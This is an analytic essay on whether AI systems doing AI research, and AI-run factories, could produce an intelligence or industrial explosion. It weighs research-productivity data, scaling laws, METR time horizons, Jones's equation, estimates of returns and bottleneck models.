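For technology to keep growing exponentially, S must also grow exponentially, and technology's growth rate then settles at S's growth rate divided by β. American research effort grew 4.3% a year from the 1930s, but the population grew only a little over 1% a year. The rest came from spending a larger share of income on research, and that share can't exceed 100%. If it were 5% today and grew 3% a year, it would reach 100% in about a century.

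### Are ideas really harder to find?

A steady percentage growth rate is a demanding standard for research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why doubling a chip's density from 32 million times its original level should take no more researchers than doubling it the first time. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers rose about three million-fold from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, each researcher was adding some 160,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971. An OECD essay makes the same point about corn. If constant research adds the same number of bushels every year, the percentage growth rate falls as yields rise, say from 1.5% to 1%, even though researchers have not become worse at their work.

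Bloom and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for the compound-interest argument, which requires exponential growth and isn't supported by equal yearly additions. Their medical results also don't depend on percentages. The number of new drugs per researcher fell even though the standard was a constant number of drugs rather than a constant growth rate.

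Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the number of researchers in that same year, although research takes years to raise productivity and the resulting knowledge gradually loses its value. Accounting for this could change the figures a good deal, especially in farming. But a fixed delay wouldn't remove the downward trend in research productivity. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate and results take ten years, using the number from ten years earlier lowers the count by the same proportion at the start and at the end.

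Researchers can also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number in a field may produce fewer than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues consider one case in which output rises with the three-quarters power of the number of researchers. In that case, research productivity for chips falls about 9-fold instead of 18-fold.

The most serious challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which uses 45 years of patents by American firms to examine separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. Firms now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to raise their productivity faster, but average growth has declined after accounting for patents.

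Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that, in an earlier version of the study, patents per research dollar had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data were too noisy to establish a real increase. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, had tripled per dollar. Asterisk blames markets in which the most productive firms no longer win customers from the others as easily as they did.

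Patents are an imperfect measure, because firms may have become keener to file them. Slow adoption can't explain the result for chips, since anyone can count the transistors on a chip already on sale. The Japanese blog post *研究開発の収益の上昇* (2025) quotes another paper that finds no general decline in research productivity but says that narrow areas such as chip design do get "fished out".

Fort and colleagues' results don't support the compound-interest argument either. The argument needs research to produce ideas and ideas to produce income, which pays for more research. This loop still slows down if ideas produce less income than they used to. Which step has weakened does matter for predictions about AI, as an essay by the American think tank EIG suggests. A large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs if ideas are scarce, but many of the new ideas will go to waste if firms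 are slow to use the ideas they already have.

### What computing power buys

AI developers have increased their inputs much faster than chip makers did. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that training compute, the number of calculations used to train leading AI models, has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes less than two years, instead of the 43 it took chip makers.

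Developers were willing to pay for this partly because the results were predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it, a pattern called a scaling law. The error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. With C for compute, and the best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text, their result is approximately

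loss = E + aC^(−0.15)

E is the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term has the same form as Wright's law. Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the avoidable error, so halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. A reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gives a slightly steeper curve, on which halving it takes about 50 times.

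These are sharply diminishing returns, but exponential growth in spending hides them. On Hoffmann's figures, the avoidable error halves about every three years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing and nothing else improved, the error would stop falling.

Developers now also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study this method. They found that scores followed an S-curve, which levelled off at different heights for different versions of the method. The score was the share of problems solved, which can't go above 100%, so some ceiling was inevitable.

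The loss doesn't show what a model can do. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and giving models the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In March 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings in three years, or one about every four and a half months.

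Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| | Recent trend | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| Training compute | 4.5-fold a year | For 2022–24, plausible values run from 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold a year | Depends on the size of model compared |
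| Improvements after initial training | 3-fold a year | Informal estimate by Anthropic |
| Capital spending by four large firms | up 77% in 2026 | Planned, and not all of it for AI |
| Human research effort, all fields | up less than 5% a year | Says little about AI companies |
| **Results** | | |
| METR time horizon | about 8-fold a year | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | The zero point is arbitrary |

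Staff numbers at AI companies have grown much faster than in research as a whole. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 ten months later, though many of them weren't researchers.

The time horizon's growth rate is uncertain too. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean 17-fold growth a year. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months, and the table uses their figure.

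Counting compute and both kinds of efficiency, inputs grow more than 30-fold a year, or about five doublings. The horizon doubles about three times a year, so, very roughly, three doublings of the horizon have taken five doublings of inputs. The periods measured don't match exactly, so the ratio could be quite different, but AI's rapid progress has clearly needed rapidly growing inputs.

### Linear or exponential?

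AI progress is exponential by METR's measure and linear by Epoch's. Part of the difference comes from the choice of scale, which Ed Felten's posts on the CITP blog discuss using chess as an example. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points. The ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten took this as a sign that exponential inputs can produce only linear progress.

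Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, so chess progress is exponential when measured by strength. Epoch's index similarly comes from a statistical model in which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a constant factor.

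In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepts that any straight line becomes an exponential on another scale, but defends Elo as the natural scale because chess officials divide players into classes 200 points wide. Those classes show only that the scale is convenient for running tournaments. One reader objected that games only rank players, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought other tasks had natural measures, such as the share of images a system misidentifies.

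The choice of measure can greatly change how we describe growth. Felten supposed that machine intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, it would have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. But if we measure the same machines by the exponential of that number, as when we use chess strength instead of Elo, their growth is roughly T^T, which is faster than any exponential. Neither measure reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that taking logarithms or exponentials never creates or removes a finite-time singularity, because if one number grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other.

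Some changes of scale do create one. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at a constant rate while it works. The length of task that it completes half the time is then 0.69 divided by that rate:

| Mistakes per 100 hours of work | 50% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 0 | infinite |

If the error rate falls linearly to zero, the METR horizon grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite when the errors stop, although nothing about the system itself is infinite. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system did this kind of computer work without error, and that it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity. He compares this infinity to the one that the equations of 1916 gave at the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

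Chess also has a ceiling on either scale, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. The program Stockfish has since passed 3,600 on one of the main computer rating lists. The estimate may therefore have been too low, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

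For the compound-interest argument, at least, the useful scale measures how much a better system adds to the resources or research that produce the next one. A program could gain 50 Elo points every year, which is the same as multiplying its odds of winning by about 1.33 each year, without making the next chip any easier to design.

### When spending reaches its limit

Dollars have a natural scale, and the amount that can be spent is limited. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Alphabet and Amazon have since raised their plans further.

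If spending kept growing 77% a year from $725 billion, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030. In 2033 it would pass $30 trillion, roughly what the world now invests in everything from houses to railways. In 2035 it would reach $124 trillion, exceeding the world's current yearly output of about $120 trillion. If world output grew at its ordinary rate, spending would overtake it only about a year later.

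So spending must slow down within a few years, and probably long before it reaches these sums, because investors will want a return. AI progress could continue even if developers kept their spending on training constant, because chips would still give them more computing for the same money. At the pace that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, with speed per dollar doubling every two and a half years, compute would grow by about 32% a year. If training methods also kept getting three times as efficient every year, the combined gain would be about 4-fold a year, compared with 13.5-fold when compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Measured in doublings, inputs would grow about half as fast as before.

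But efficiency may not keep improving at that rate once compute grows more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions, and attributed most of them to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. For small models, efficiency had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates suggested. Some of the gains credited to better methods may therefore depend on larger budgets.

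New methods also have to come from research. If they get harder to find, as better chips did, keeping up a threefold gain every year will take more and more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, so most of the extra work would have to come from AI systems.

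## Could AI research become self-reinforcing?

When AI systems do AI research, they can produce new systems that also do research, much as a dividing cell produces another cell that can divide. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. Their paper concentrates on software because a company can put a new program to work almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

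### A workforce made of software

Copying a program is quick, so the number of artificial researchers depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could produce about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may not be true.

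Bacteria take many generations to fill a flask, but a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow on the first day. After that, the number of copies would grow only if the company bought more chips or found ways to do the same work with less computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares such gains in efficiency to population growth. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria multiplied and improved through separate processes that ran at very different speeds. With AI researchers, a more efficient design directly allows more copies, which can look for the next improvement.

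### Jones's idea equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that most models of this loop now use:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' formula in the previous section is the case where λ is 1.

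With a constant number of researchers, r is 1 − β, as before. In Jones's own account, a growing population keeps technology growing exponentially.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Write C for the amount of computing power and let A stand for the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research each unit of computing can do. The workforce is then L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

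dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, r is therefore 1 + λ − β. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. But it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. This reasoning is similar to Kremer's, except that chips and software replace food and parents.

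The two cases below have the same exponents, swapped. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

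The formula reaches infinity after 5.3 years in the first case but never does in the second, even though AI systems do all the research in both. Full automation is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, contrary to what Good thought in 1965.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because A measures how many workers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Tadepalli objects to treating number and cleverness as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues conclude that cleverer systems might add more to research than the equation allows.

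### Estimating the returns

Most studies report the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research". (Many also call it r, but it isn't the exponent used here, although both pass 1 at the same point.) The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some years, the ratio can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli's figures imply that the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

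Several groups have made similar calculations for other software. They include Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), and Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Tadepalli compares their results:

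| Study | Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

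Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Even a single study can give figures on both sides of 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses a typical return for software of about 1.25, taken from a study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho that found 0.83 for chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from the same study that hyperbolic growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive.

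Chan and colleagues work through a favourable estimate. The average of Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The same formula reaches infinity at month 19, so this forecast relies on it until just before it must fail. The λ is also unusual, because a value above 1 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, while economists normally assume they make less than twice as much. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the ratio the same, the tenfold acceleration arrives in month 23.

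The larger problem, raised in the previous section, is that some past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up with them. If compute stops growing, capability stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. If past gains did depend on growing compute, the true returns with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the table suggests.

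Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Most of the studies measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work turned out to be useful. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, so the returns could be higher than estimated.

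### How short can a generation get?

An early version of the loop comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

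2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Solomonoff's 1985 example is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, and its formula gives infinite speed after four years. It assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but chip makers have needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up their pace. It also assumes that everything else, including building factories, speeds up as much as thinking does.

Ord's 2026 paper asks what happens when it doesn't. An equation for dA/dt treats feedback as instantaneous, as if every tiny improvement helped at once with the next. In practice a successor has to be designed, trained and tested before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and replaces the smooth curve with steps. The growth law dA/dt = A², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A instead increases by A² at the end of each round, it goes

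1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This grows faster than any exponential, but A is finite after any number of rounds. If each round takes three months, only 40 fit into a decade, so A can't become infinite in that time, however much each round adds.

From this, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The sum of the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, must be finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The improvements must also add up to infinity.

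Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ year and so on, their total time still grows without limit. Whether there is a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly generations shorten, as two of Ord's examples show. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows astronomically fast but there is no singularity. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is a singularity even though each generation adds only 1/n to A.

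A shrinking doubling time is therefore poor evidence that a singularity is coming. If every round takes three months but multiplies capability first by 2, then by 4, then by 16, and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, its growth would be super-exponential, but capability would never become infinite at a finite date.

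Some continuous formulas also avoid a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA log A, which gives his double exponential. He reasoned that each of A researchers might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a related case, where each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to technology's growth rate. If AI systems are the researchers and A is their efficiency, this has the same form as Kurzweil's equation, so it gives no finite-time singularity either.

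Progress can be fast without a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a power law instead of a logarithm and make what they consider a cautious assumption about the growth of AI labour. They calculate that technology in general could advance about 50-fold in a decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but the gains from improving only that software will probably run out quickly. Better methods of initial training take months to develop, and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, a single training run can now last three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

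Suppose the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the loop reaches that limit after 24 generations, a little over nine years in, and then completes 12 a year. If each generation improves the system by the same percentage, growth is exponential from that point.

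Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress will follow an S-curve. At first, human researchers produce ordinary exponential progress. As AI takes over more of their work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, it flattens as it nears a ceiling. That ceiling might come from the limits of computer chips, neural networks or the available training data, and could be far below anything like perfect intelligence.

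A constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year, which Ord regards as dangerous even without further acceleration.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calls it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster until it far exceeds human intelligence, and he argues that supporters haven't given correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, any part of a process that can't be improved holds back the rest, and physical resources are limited. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

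Thorstad's first reason is that β is positive, which Bloom and colleagues' results support. But acceleration requires only that λ is larger than β. The researchers in Bloom's data were also people, and better chips didn't create more of them. Thorstad's objection would be decisive if the returns to research were clearly below 1, but the estimates above don't show that. The estimates don't show that returns clearly exceed 1 either, so Thorstad is right that Good's conclusion needs much more support than Good gave it.

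The argument from linear gains is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale, as the chess ratings in the previous section showed. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but a self-reinforcing loop could transform AI long before reaching them. The strongest objection to an explosion may be that AI can't improve some parts of research.

### What the remaining tasks can hold up

Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, and AI completes nine of them instantly. The remaining step still takes as long as before, so the whole project is only ten times faster. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that people still do take up a growing share of the cost, so automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth.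 In some versions of their model, however, automating every research task produces a singularity.

William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, cheaper computing makes up a growing share of the economy and growth accelerates. If it can't, the other inputs limit growth. His tests of economic data suggested that a singularity wasn't near, though the data predate today's AI systems.

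One reply is that people can move. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks, all the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth. In Tadepalli's model, the most that research can then achieve, even with unlimited computing, is

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. Here h is the share of tasks that still need people, and σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. With h at a tenth and σ at 0, where every task is needed in a fixed proportion, the limit is tenfold. With σ at 0.61, the value that Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, it is about 370-fold. A bottleneck can therefore be severe or barely noticeable for a long time, and no one has measured σ for AI research with any precision.

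The limit also rises as h shrinks. Tadepalli shows that growth can keep accelerating even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the share of tasks that need people and the computing power needed to run AI systems both keep falling fast enough. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon (see the previous section) and the lengths of the 96 tasks it is based on to estimate how fast the human share falls. These suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. On the central figures, doubling cumulative research then raises the limit on research about 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise that acceleration requires. Efficiency meets its own requirement only narrowly, at 1.07 doublings.

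When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the simulated cases. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so, as Tadepalli warns, it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. In another 37% of cases, the human share fell fast enough but efficiency didn't rise fast enough. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of all cases.

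The first condition is probably harder to meet than it looks. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite way to score the answer. Tadepalli has to assume that only a task's length makes it hard to automate, but choosing a good research question differs from fixing a program in more than length.

Algorithms can have bottlenecks too. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that has to run two processes, each of which uses some of the total compute. If AI research reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing and can't improve the other, total efficiency rises for a while and then stops. If both processes start out using the same amount of compute, total efficiency can at most double. They expect spurts of growth like this because AI is likely to help most where it can quickly check whether an idea works.

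The need for experiments may limit AI research more than the supply of human labour does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, and their results range from quite well to not at all. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can't make up for it if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, and an intelligence explosion based on software alone would then be impossible. But developers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, and AI researchers might get better at this.

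Progress in chips could loosen this limit. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model software and hardware research as a network in which each can speed up the other. They find that explosive growth is possible in principle despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through both fields quickly enough. Higher revenue from AI can also pay for more chips, but this feedback loop is much slower than copying software.

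### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own automation:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research work led by its Claude models | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
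| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Gain in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Anthropic staff's own estimates |
| Gain in productivity with AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | Technical workers' own estimates, surveyed by METR |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |

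These figures all come from companies that sell the systems or from the workers themselves. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but no comparable trial has measured the effect of today's systems on AI research itself.

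The 26% comes from Anthropic's automation index, which Marina Favaro and P. Wright described in a September 2026 post. They divided the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude "leads" a task when it does the work with only high-level human supervision. Even if that 26% now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. This is consistent with the same post, in which Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the speed-up may be larger.

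OpenAI says practically all its teams use AI, including to train and evaluate future models. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's tests of finding faults in research code, though experienced researchers can pass them in hours or days. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

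Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop by dividing it into three links. First, efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in effort has gone with a rise of about 1% in efficiency. Second, multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The third link is how much each extra point adds to research effort. The loop can sustain its own acceleration only if the product of the three numbers exceeds 1, so each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

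The estimate for the third link spreads the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. The required gain was roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

This figure is very rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves and because research also depends on computing, which AI assistance doesn't supply. The estimate is also for a different model, Mythos Preview. But the gain may have been uneven. If all of it had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising. Two of them say in a research note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they can't rule out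 a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9% a point, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. In the same model, if the number of human researchers keeps growing at a steady rate, feedback of that strength eventually makes efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without any. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar effect using a reproduction number, like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Below 1, the feedback can't amplify itself, but AI in that model still reaches high capability sooner than it would without feedback.

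Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases where efficiency grows slowest, but occurs in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove more of the uncertainty than learning all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure this rate on their own models. They also know how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems to do research, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no published data.

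## How fast could automated factories copy themselves?

A company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI researcher almost at once, but making another robot requires mining metal, making motors and chips, and assembling the parts in a factory. If AI-controlled machines did all this work, including building the factories, they could multiply without waiting for more human workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this growth an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note that they describe as rough. They expect a network of factories, not any single robot, to copy itself by making the parts for the machines that build more factories.

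### Three stages

In Davidson and Hadshar's account, people at first still do the physical work while AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume a twofold gain from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, a threefold gain from running every firm as well as the top firms, and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. These gains multiply to 12, which they round down. The increase would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

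Robots then replace the human workers and can build more robots, which can build more in turn. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect these machines to copy themselves fastest, because small objects take less time to build.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the robot stage's starting speed is based on American manufacturing. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that output had been new equipment and buildings, matching the original stock would have taken about two years, or 17 months if the new equipment started work as soon as it was ready. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to make this two to four times faster.

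The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years. If the number of robots doubled in months, manufacturers would need new factories just as quickly. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI management, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year, though their appendix ends with the more cautious "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

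### From a year to a few weeks

If the technology stays the same, so does the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of days or weeks by adding a learning curve. When experience halves the cost of a robot, the same factories can make twice as many a year, so the growth rate doubles. Studies of other industries suggest that the cost might halve after production has doubled between one and five times. Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly what Wright found for aeroplanes.

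A cheaper solar panel makes the next one cheaper only if customers buy more of them. A cheaper robot also adds to the capacity to make robots. Write N for the number of robots and b for the exponent in Wright's law. If few robots wear out, cumulative production is roughly N, and

dN/dt = kN^(1+b)

So r is 1 + b. Any learning at all pushes it above 1 and makes the growth hyperbolic:

| Doublings that halve the cost | Learning rate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first takes a year |
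|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 years |
| 3 | 21% | 1.33 | 79% | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 13% | 1.2 | 87% | 7.7 years |

In the middle row, nine doublings take just over four years, and by then the doubling time has fallen to six and a half weeks.

The doubling time can't keep shrinking forever, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate its lower limit. They exclude bacteria, which may be too simple to build complex machines, and look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast the number of robots could double.

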